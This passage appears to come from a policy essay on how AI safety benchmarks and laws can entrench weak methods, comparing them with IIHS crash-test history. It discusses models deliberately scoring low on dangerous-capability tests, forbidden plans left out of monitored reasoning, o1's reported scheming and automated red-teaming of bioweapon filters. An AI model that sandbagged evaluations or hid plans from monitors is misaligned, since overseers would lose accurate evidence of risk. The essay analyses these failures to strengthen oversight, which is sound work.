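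One exemption in the Code could still make a misleading score more harmful. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a given risk if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the earlier one on light-weight benchmarks. If it scored low because it recognised the benchmarks, the signatory could skip the outside tests most likely to reveal the mistake. The Code reduces this danger by requiring a safety margin and ruling out the exemption where the signatory has other reasons to suspect greater risk.

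The earlier model may be one the company released before the Code appeared, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. The company must know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. This rule saves work on models that people have used for a long time without serious harm. It also makes 2025 practice the baseline for some later comparisons.

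The EU's code therefore fixes the use of capability tiers but lets companies decide where to set the tiers and how to test for them. Pistillo recounts that an earlier draft asked signatories to define tiers, where possible, "on a fixed and comparable scale" across companies. The final text requires only that the tiers be measurable. This change makes it easier for a company to replace a bad threshold, but harder for outsiders to notice that one company's threshold is much weaker than another's.

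California's law reinforces a custom, because capability thresholds were common before the state required developers to describe them. A Californian developer could in principle describe an unusual approach, but would have to explain it to regulators who are used to thresholds.

### Outside cyber testing

Developers often hire outside specialists to test whether a model can break into computer systems. The specialists give the model a target, usually a simulated network, and watch how far it gets. They may have skills that the developer lacks, and they have less reason to want a reassuring result. But the arrangement depends on the test staying within its boundaries, because a model that attacks a real system by mistake causes the kind of harm the test was supposed to help prevent.

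That assumption failed more than once in 2026, when models from several developers reached real organisations. The cases at Meta and Google involved the same contractor. A company that hires a respected outside tester gets the tester's experience, but also any weakness in how the tester separates its exercises from the real world.

Sharing a testing contractor can make incidents less likely but expose more developers when one occurs. Suppose five developers hire five different contractors, and each contractor has a 10% chance of a flaw that lets a model reach a real system. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one developer has an incident is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. If all five hire the same contractor and its flaw affects every client, the chance of any incident falls to 10%, but an incident at one developer means the other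 four are exposed too.

The average number of developers affected is 0.5 in both cases. With a shared contractor, trouble is rarer but more widespread, and it is easier to correct because one repair protects everyone. The danger is greatest when nobody notices the flaw for a long time. With five contractors, one that worked differently might reveal the others' mistakes, but a single contractor's clients have nothing to compare it with.

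If five contractors follow the same guidance for cyber tests, the flaws in their methods are no longer independent, so hiring different companies gives less protection than it seems to. A common standard would therefore need better evidence behind it than any single contractor's procedure.

Besides running their own tests, signatories to the European Commission's Code must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models for each compulsory risk, including cyberattacks. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, suitable information security protocols and an agreement to protect confidential information. The security protocols might cover separating tests from real systems, but the Code doesn't specifically list this among the evaluators' qualifications, so a company could choose an evaluator that keeps secrets well but runs tests carelessly.

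These qualifications may also encourage companies to use the same testers. Few organisations are likely to combine skill in cyberattacks, experience with AI models and tight security, and a contractor with one approved client will find it easier to win a second. If a company can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, it may proceed without one but must account for the added uncertainty. This exception prevents a shortage of testers from blocking every release, though it would apply most often when an incident had made suitable testers scarce.

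Even an example in the Code might become a norm. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That would be an improvement for a developer that had allowed a week, but one that had allowed two months could now cite the Code to justify a shorter test, even though the Code also requires enough time for the particular risk and method.

California's law is much less demanding. Developers must describe how they use third parties and publish how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer could apparently report that none did. Illinois will require an outside auditor, but the auditor will check the company's compliance and won't have to test its models.

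European rules have made outside testing hard to avoid for the most capable models, but contractors still follow custom when they run cyber tests. Developers can therefore correct a flawed procedure at once. They could also demand more variety among contractors, which no current rule requires.

### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read these steps for signs of trouble, such as a plan to get around a restriction. This can reveal a problem before the model acts and help explain what went wrong afterwards.

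Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if it contains the thoughts that matter. A model might solve an easy problem without writing anything down, or write an explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer. It might also use abbreviations or phrases that people can't follow. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing about forbidden plans, the model may learn to leave the plans out of its reasoning but still carry them out.

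OpenAI reported that monitoring written reasoning was less reliable for GPT-6 Astra. Less reliable monitoring can make a model look safer. Suppose a model attempts 100 forbidden actions, mentions 80 of them in its reasoning, and the monitor catches 90% of those it mentions. The developer sees 72 alerts. If the next model attempts the same number but mentions only 50, the developer sees 45. Without another way to count the attempts, the developer might conclude that the model's behaviour had improved by more than a third.

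A developer can test for this by giving a model a task on which the developer knows it will break a rule, then checking how often the monitor detects the violation. But a model that recognises the test may write differently than it would in ordinary use, a weakness this check shares with dangerous-capability evaluations.

No current code or law requires developers to monitor a model's reasoning. The EU Code lists monitoring hidden chains of thought as one of eleven examples of how a company might watch a model after release, and it includes making reasoning more transparent among its examples of emerging safeguards. Signatories must give some outside evaluators access to a released model's chain of thought, but only "if available". SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight, but does not mention written reasoning.

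Laws are therefore unlikely to freeze this method, but they also do little to preserve it. A developer could build a model whose reasoning nobody can read, perhaps because that is cheaper, and still comply with the Code as long as the developer controlled the risks in other ways. The Code does give a less readable chain of thought as an example of what a company might need to report to the EU's AI Office. The office could therefore learn that the method was failing, but no rule would require the company to fix it.

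The law leaves open the use of models' written reasoning as a safeguard, which may be the right balance for now. If the Code required monitoring, companies might keep reporting the number of alerts after the alerts had stopped being informative. Requiring developers to keep this reasoning readable would protect a useful source of evidence, but it could also prevent them from adopting a safer design that doesn't produce such reasoning. The future of this safeguard depends mainly on how developers build and train their models.

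### Is it too early to write methods into rules?

Roberts and Ziosi make the fullest case against standardising methods at the frontier. Traditional standards bodies need consensus, and experts can't reach it where the research is unsettled. Including more people can slow the work further, because newcomers reopen questions that others had nearly agreed on. A certificate for a model may also soon lose its value, since developers keep changing their models.

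They recommend that ISO and similar organisations standardise well-established management practices and leave detailed technical tests to faster institutions, such as industry groups and government AI safety institutes. For example, a formal standard might require a company to evaluate its models, while an institute regularly publishes and replaces the tests. Bodies such as ISO have moved towards established problems since the 1990s, when newer organisations took over much of the work on internet standards.

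The interviews were about fairness in language models, and Roberts and Ziosi say that their case study does not represent every area of AI. People disagree more about what fairness means than about whether a model should help build a nerve agent. Consensus on how to test models for weapons risks might therefore be easier to reach, but it might also be harder, because a committee with members from 45 countries is a poor place to discuss exactly what dangerous information a model can provide.

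*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that a group of like-minded governments, drawn from those that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, would be well suited to setting standards for safety thresholds. It rates this arrangement high for expertise and speed but low for legitimacy, because most of the world would be excluded. China would not be a member, so Chinese companies might see little reason to follow the standards.

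Pistillo argues for more standardisation. When he wrote, some companies had made no commitment to precautions, and the others' frameworks were too different to compare. He proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of precursory capabilities, which are the simpler abilities a model would need before it could do something very dangerous. For instance, a model might need to be able to find a vulnerable machine and transfer large files without help before it could copy itself onto other computers. Developers could test for these abilities separately and get an earlier warning. The Frontier Model Forum could start by seeking agreement among its members while the standards bodies worked on the list.

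Such a shared list would make it harder for a company to define a danger so that its own model never met the definition. But the list could also become outdated. Pistillo points out that OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest public model. By the time he wrote in January 2025, a later model, o1, had shown signs of scheming (pursuing a goal while hiding this from people), an ability the framework did not cover. A company can add a missing ability to its own framework within weeks, but an ISO committee that took 18 months would have published even its first version too late.

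Delaying rules would not have prevented common practices from forming. Developers copied capability thresholds from one another before any law mentioned them, and the largest developers hired outside cyber testers without a standards committee telling them to. Weak practices also persisted. Companies promised outside audits without saying what the auditors would examine, or named no threshold at which they would stop.

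Most current rules also avoid the mistake that made the four-hour antibiotic limit harmful, which was to reward everyone for meeting a single number whatever the circumstances. The American laws can expose a superficial method without forcing other developers to adopt it. The EU Code goes further, but even its capability tiers allow different tests and other evidence about risk.

The EU Code defines best practice as what AI providers accept as the best way to assess and limit risks at a given time. It places the state of the art beyond that, so signatories can't always rely on common practice. But an official deciding whether a company's test is good enough will need something to compare it with, and other companies' tests are the easiest comparison. If most of them use the same method, an open-ended legal duty could gradually become a duty to use that method, without any change to the text.

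## What keeps a benchmark from freezing weak practice?

American car crash tests specify a method in detail, including the speed of the car and how much of its front hits the barrier. A carmaker can design for that one crash and neglect others, and for a few years some did. But the organisation behind the best-known tests has revised them several times, usually after finding gaps in them. Its experience helps in judging the provisions that might keep an AI safety benchmark open to better methods. All of these provisions have drawbacks, and most could also help a developer that wants to do less on safety.

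### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, began its crash ratings in 1995. In its first test, 40% of the car's width took the impact at 40 miles per hour, and IIHS rated the result good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Eventually nearly every new model earned a good rating, but people still died in these cars. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers involved only a front corner, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). An impact there misses most of the structure that protects occupants.

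In 2012 IIHS therefore added a small-overlap test, in which only 25% of the car's width hits the barrier. Of the first vehicles it tested, about 10% earned a good rating and 40% earned a poor one. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had since changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating.

But the IIHS rating test hit only the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. When IIHS tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's cabin caved in 13 inches more on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. In *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, Mueller and Nolan (2016) attribute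 the differences in ratings mainly to this kind of collapse.

Only two of the seven SUVs looked asymmetrical after engineers removed the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but still did considerably worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the side that IIHS tested. It is similarly hard to find a safety framework's weaknesses by reading it.

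The carmakers had a reasonable excuse, since IIHS had encouraged them to strengthen the driver's side first if this let them improve more models quickly. But a temporary fix can last for years. For example, the 2014 Forester's marginal passenger-side rating still applied to the 2018 model.

IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. In the first results, reported in IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), ten cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. These were midsize cars rather than SUVs, so comparing the two sets of results can't show exactly how much designs had improved. But Becky Mueller, who oversaw the new test, believed some carmakers had acted on IIHS's 2016 announcement that it might add one. If so, publishing the benchmark's blind spot led to some improvement before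 the benchmark itself changed.

Better ratings do seem to mean fewer deaths. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) compared driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash, adjusting for driver age and sex and vehicle type and weight. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% could be due to chance. The effect in corner crashes is probably larger, because the data cover all frontal crashes, but carmakers that did well on the test may also have made their cars safer in other ways. In *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, Farmer (2005) found a trend towards fewer deaths in vehicles rated better on the 1995 test, but it varied between groups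 of vehicles and was not always statistically significant.

In *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, IIHS staff Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026) also estimated the whole programme's effect by calculating how many more people would have died if the share of cars with good ratings had never risen. For example, suppose that 1,000 people a year die in some type of crash, that a good rating cuts the risk of death by 20%, and that the share of good-rated cars has risen from 10% to 60%. With no good-rated cars, about 1,136 people would have died (1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.6)). With the original 10%, about 1,114 would have died, so the increase in good-rated cars saved about 114 lives that year.

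By this method, the tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The original frontal test accounts for 24,920 of them, a side-impact test for 18,224, the driver-side small-overlap test for about 3,600, and the newer passenger-side test for only 185. The total is much less certain than it looks, because IIHS is assessing its own work and did not adjust for drivers' ages or the weight of their cars. Schumacher and colleagues also note that the federal road safety agency, in its own study, mostly declined to credit any testing programme with saving lives, because carmakers were adopting other safety technology at the same time.

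IIHS also retires tests. In 2022 it dropped its roof strength test, introduced in 2009, because virtually every vehicle was earning a good rating. Schumacher and colleagues add that federal rules by then required similar strength, but elsewhere in the paper they place the federal requirement near the bottom of the range IIHS rated marginal. If the second description is right, carmakers can now build weaker roofs than those that earned good ratings. Retiring a test that everybody passes saves money, but it can also remove the incentive to keep meeting the standard.

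### Learning from accidents and from audits

IIHS could find the weakness in its first test because enough people crashed in good-rated cars to reveal a pattern. The owner of an AI benchmark could do something similar by checking, whenever a high-scoring developer had a serious incident, whether one of the criteria should have caught the problem, and publishing what it found. In 2026 this would have drawn attention to outside cyber testing, because developers could earn credit for hiring a contractor whose exercises let a model reach real organisations.

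The drawback is that somebody has to suffer harm first, and catastrophes may be too rare to form a pattern. Reports of near misses would help, but companies have reasons to keep them quiet. One dramatic incident can also lead to a rule that would prevent only that incident.

A benchmark's owner can look for faults earlier by auditing the method itself, for instance by training a model to have a known dangerous ability and checking whether the test detects it. This takes much more expert time than a compliance audit, and the people who designed the test may not welcome the result.

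The model benchmark SWE-bench Verified lost its main sponsor after an audit of this kind. It contains 500 programming problems, and automatic tests check a model's solutions. OpenAI published it in 2024, and other developers widely reported their scores on it. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop using the benchmark. At least six software engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

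The most common fault, affecting 35.5% of the problems in the audit, was tests that required details a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in the instructions. A safety criterion has the same fault if it credits one technique but not another that works equally well. The models that OpenAI checked had also been trained on some of the problems or solutions, so higher scores no longer reliably meant greater skill.

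OpenAI could stop using the benchmark at once because it needed nobody's permission. But it recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, before auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's problems are broken and retracts the recommendation. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still shows results for the original benchmark, under the label "Flawed". This is a reasonable compromise because it keeps old results comparable and warns new readers. Safety scorecards could use a similar label for a criterion whose value is in doubt.

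### Leaving room for other methods

The most direct way to keep a benchmark from freezing a method is to leave the method unspecified. Yoo (2026) argues in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* for standards based on performance requirements, with acceptable levels of risk measured against what would realistically happen otherwise. He cites similar advice from Australia's Productivity Commission, which wants governments to regulate outcomes because "technology-specific approaches" can "quickly become outdated".

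Comparing a risk with the realistic alternative makes sense for, say, a medical AI system that replaces doctors, who also make mistakes. But for frontier developers, the realistic alternative may be a competitor's dangerous model, so an outcome requirement based on this comparison would have the same drawbacks as a marginal-risk clause.

A numerical limit can also become a target. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out that if a regulator sets a maximum and compliance costs money, companies have a reason to get as close to it as they can. A developer far below the limit might then save money by letting its risk rise.

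An equivalence clause keeps the clarity of a named method but lets a developer substitute another. The EU's Code of Practice has such clauses for security measures, and its introduction encourages new methods more generally. There, signatories agree that if a developer can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, others should consider adopting those means. This passage guides the reading of the Code's commitments but doesn't override them, so signatories still have to keep capability tiers. California's SB 53 has no equivalence clause for safety methods and hardly needs one, because it already lets developers choose their methods.

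The hard part of using an equivalence clause is proving that the alternative method is equivalent. Anthropic published an unusually clear example of such a proof in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in October 2026. The company had been paying outside researchers to find ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and it then built an automated system to do the same job. The system and the researchers worked on the same eight questions against the same three generations of filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the researchers had weeks or months.

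The comparison was fair in that both methods had the same targets and Anthropic had announced in advance what would count as success. But Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and eight questions can't show whether the system would find a kind of attack that no human had tried. If a benchmark gave credit for paying outside researchers, Anthropic's evidence would justify accepting the automated system for these filters, at least until someone had repeated the comparison with new questions, but not for every other use.

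### Review dates and published reasons

A review date forces the owners of a rule to look at it even when nobody has complained. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks "at least once per year" and update them as appropriate. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". Signatories of the EU Code must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate. They must keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art" and record how and why they changed them. They must also normally update the risk report for each of their most capable models at least every six months.

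These duties apply to the developers' own frameworks. They don't make anyone reconsider what the Code or the law requires in those frameworks. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year, but mainly to the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. The AI Act directs the EU's AI Office to encourage revision of codes of practice, especially as new standards appear. Neither law makes a method lapse if nobody renews it, so capability tiers stay in place unless an official who doubts that they still work persuades others to act.

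An expiry date reverses this, because the method's supporters have to make the case for keeping it. It also creates uncertainty, so a developer may hesitate to spend millions on a laboratory trial if the results might no longer count under the benchmark in a year.

Published reasons help outsiders tell whether a change is an improvement or a retreat. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind explained why it had loosened its framework, but Anthropic's roadmap has a dated list of changes with explanations that readers can dispute. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed a security project by four and a half months so that staff could work on broader security improvements. In October it renamed a goal from "provable inference" to "inference verification", which means checking that a model's outputs really come from that model. It made the change because the old name suggested too narrow a method, and so might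 have entrenched one technique.

Some of the other entries are less reassuring. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data against the principles it wants its models to follow. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing its existing reviews had missed. The explanation is plausible, but a poor check would also have found nothing. The company also considered a test of extreme security "broadly" complete, although it had not concentrated on the physical protection such security would need. Readers can make these criticisms only because Anthropic published its reasons, which gives a cautious company an incentive to publish less. A legal duty like California's makes publishing harder to avoid, though a company could still meet it with a few vague sentences.

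### Who should keep the standard up to date?

Someone has to read the incident reports, check claims of equivalence and decide what to renew. Manheim and colleagues propose an AI audit standards board to do this work. They argue that a standard written for ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023, when the product had new models and could handle images. They think AI needs a permanent body to keep changing the standard, and that a better document alone would not have solved the problem.

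Manheim and colleagues model their proposed AI board on accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board routinely issues guidance when companies raise new questions. The AI board would set broad principles, such as openness about how a developer trained and tested a model, and add minimum rules where necessary. When a new kind of model appeared, the board could explain how the principles applied without rewriting them. Regulators, developers, auditors and members of the public would take part. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report every serious failure they find, even if the developer fixes it before release. Other developers could then learn from the failure, and the board would find out which tests were catching problems.

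A single board would also give lobbyists one place to focus their efforts. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they can pay people to attend every meeting. Manheim and colleagues concede that the board alone would not prevent companies from gaining control of the rules, though they think open proceedings would make its progress easier to see.

Roberts and Ziosi would instead divide the updating between formal bodies such as ISO and the faster institutions that write detailed tests. Those institutions could then replace a test without a new vote at ISO. The industry group MLCommons already writes model benchmarks that could serve as such tests, and it has a formal link to the ISO and IEC committee on AI.

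Government institutes have only weak links to that committee, according to Roberts and Ziosi, so a standard could refer to tests that the committee had little part in choosing. Faster procedures also allow less scrutiny. ISO and IEC already have a fast track for documents that outsiders write, and Roberts and Ziosi warn that it makes corporate influence easier. The slow route is also vulnerable to this influence. Each country has one vote, and some of their interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once.

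The two proposals differ on how many standards there should be. Manheim and colleagues think a growing number of inconsistent standards does harm, because companies ignore them or can't tell which ones matter. Roberts and Ziosi also worry about forum shopping, in which a company picks the rules that suit it best, but they accept several institutions if each has a clear role.

The crash tests provide some evidence for having several benchmarks. When IIHS ran its older, 40% test on the passenger's side of two SUVs, both did well, including the RAV4 that had done badly in the narrower test. According to Mueller, this was because countries where people drive on the left run the wider test on the other side of the car, so carmakers that sell worldwide had to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the narrower test, so carmakers could neglect the side that test didn't hit. Two cars are not much evidence,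 but the results suggest that a second benchmark can expose what the first one misses.

Competition between benchmarks helps in this way only if companies can't choose their examiner. A carmaker that sells worldwide faces both tests. An AI developer that could pick one of three certificates would probably pick the easiest, and the organisations that issue them would have a reason to make theirs easier. Independent scorecards avoid this problem because they grade companies whether or not the companies ask. Certificates could avoid it too if a regulator assigned the examiner.

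### One criterion in three wordings

A criterion's wording matters most when a method begins to fail. Suppose a benchmark covers the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and one of its criteria has three proposed versions.

- Named test: run Evaluation E before each release, and add safeguards if the model scores 50% or more.
- Risk limit: before each release without extra safeguards, show by the best available evidence that the chance of the model being able to give a beginner serious help is below 15%.
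- Expiring test: run Evaluation E before each release, or prove that another method works at least as well. Evaluation E counts for six months, and then the authors must renew or replace it.

In this invented example, the benchmark takes effect in January, and a developer releases a new model every four months, starting in April. In March, researchers discover that the latest models recognise Evaluation E and often deliberately do badly on it. The numbers that follow are also invented.

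A developer that runs the test named in the benchmark gets full marks even if the score is low. If a committee takes 18 months to revise the benchmark, the developer may have released five models by then using a test that everyone knows is unreliable. It could also run a better test, but it would have to pay for that itself, and a worrying result might delay its model while competitors released theirs.

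Under the risk limit, the discovery matters immediately because it changes how likely a low-scoring model is to be dangerous. Suppose experts give a new model a 50% chance of being dangerous before testing it, and a harmless model gets a low score 90% of the time. If a dangerous model gets a low score only 10% of the time, the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. That chance rises as dangerous models get better at hiding their abilities.

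| How often a dangerous model gets a low score | Chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 14% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 70% | 44% |

If models now hide their abilities so well that 70% of dangerous ones get a low score, the April model doesn't meet the 15% limit on this evidence, and the developer has to find better evidence or add safeguards. But the 70% is hard to measure because these models conceal what they can do. A developer that estimated 15% instead of 70% would calculate a 14% chance that the model is dangerous and release it. The risk limit therefore adapts faster than the named test if an independent expert makes the estimate, but it may offer little protection if the developer does.

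With the expiring test, the April model can still pass based on Evaluation E. The August model can't, unless the authors renew the evaluation despite the evidence, so the developer releases one model instead of five after an unreliable test. If the developer already has a better method in April, it can use that method immediately.

The new method and Evaluation E will give different results on current models because Evaluation E is failing, so a proof of equivalence that required matching results would rule out the better method. A fair comparison would use older models that don't recognise Evaluation E, or models that the testers have trained to hide a known ability. The clause should also require evidence that the new method detects dangerous models, rather than evidence that it reproduces the old scores.

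The authors also have to decide what happens if they miss their own deadline. If the whole requirement lapsed, the developer could release the August model without any test. It would be safer if Evaluation E stopped counting as sufficient evidence after six months, but the developer still had to show that the risk is within the limit.

Making criteria expire frequently creates a lot of work. If SaferAI reviewed each of its 65 criteria every six months, it would have to do 130 reviews a year, or about one every two working days. Most would probably become a formality. A short period makes sense for evaluations, which new models can defeat within months, but the requirement for a board risk committee could go several years between reviews.

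### Who has to prove that a change is an improvement?

A developer can use an equivalence clause to replace a quiz with a laboratory trial, or the reverse. Review dates have the same weakness, since a developer can use its annual review to tighten or loosen its framework. A rigid benchmark would have made it harder for xAI to replace "would" with "may", but also harder for Anthropic to drop its plans for later capability levels after its tests had stopped giving clear answers.

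How strictly to judge new methods depends on whether approving a harmful one does more damage than rejecting a good one. Suppose developers propose ten new methods, six that would improve safety and four that would weaken it. A lenient judge approves all six good methods and three of the harmful ones. A strict judge approves three good methods and no harmful ones. If each good method approved adds one point and each harmful one subtracts one, both judges end up with three points. If each harmful method subtracts two points, the strict judge still has three but the lenient judge has zero.

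For risks such as biological weapons, a weaker method could do far more damage than a slightly better one would prevent, which favours the strict judge. Developers also choose which changes to propose, and they will more often propose ones that save them money. Their proposals may therefore include more weaker methods than a random selection would.

But strictness is also risky, because an old method can get worse while the judge deliberates. The benchmark can reduce this risk by requiring less evidence for some decisions. A developer should need no permission to add a test or to run a new one beside the old. Anyone, including an outside researcher or an employee, should be able to start a review with reasonable evidence that a method named in the benchmark is failing. Only a developer that wants to stop doing something should need strong evidence. The developer should have to supply that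 evidence because it has the models, the test results and the money, and because it gains from the change.

Under this arrangement, developers would have to run both tests for two or three releases, and a small company might struggle to pay for that. The results would at least provide the data to decide between the tests. The benchmark would still need expiry dates, because if dropping a test is always hard, old tests will accumulate until they crowd out useful work.

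SB 53 and the EU Code place the burden of proof differently. Under SB 53, nobody has to approve a developer's reasons for a change, and the state can't act simply because the new method is worse. To use an alternative to a specific security measure, a signatory of the EU Code has to show that the alternative achieves the same aim, and the AI Office can ask for the evidence. The EU's approach protects better against backsliding, as long as the office has enough experts to recognise a bad argument.

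A developer's proposal shouldn't be judged by the developer or by a contractor that depends on the developer for further work. Competitors know the subject but may want to block a method that gives someone else an advantage, or approve a cheap one they want to use themselves. That leaves a regulator or an independent board with its own technical staff.

The organization that assigns ratings can let others run some of the tests. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) lets carmakers run the passenger-side test if the car already has a good driver-side rating. Carmakers must follow IIHS's procedure and submit the video and data. IIHS staff then assign the rating, and occasionally repeat a test to check the results. IIHS introduced this arrangement partly because it couldn't test every car itself. An AI board could likewise let developers compare an old method with a new one, as long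 as the board set the procedure, saw the raw results and sometimes repeated the comparison with AI models the developer had not chosen.

Even an independent judge may keep an old method to avoid blame for a new one. The judge should therefore have to publish its reasons whether it approves or refuses a method, and decide before the developer's next release.
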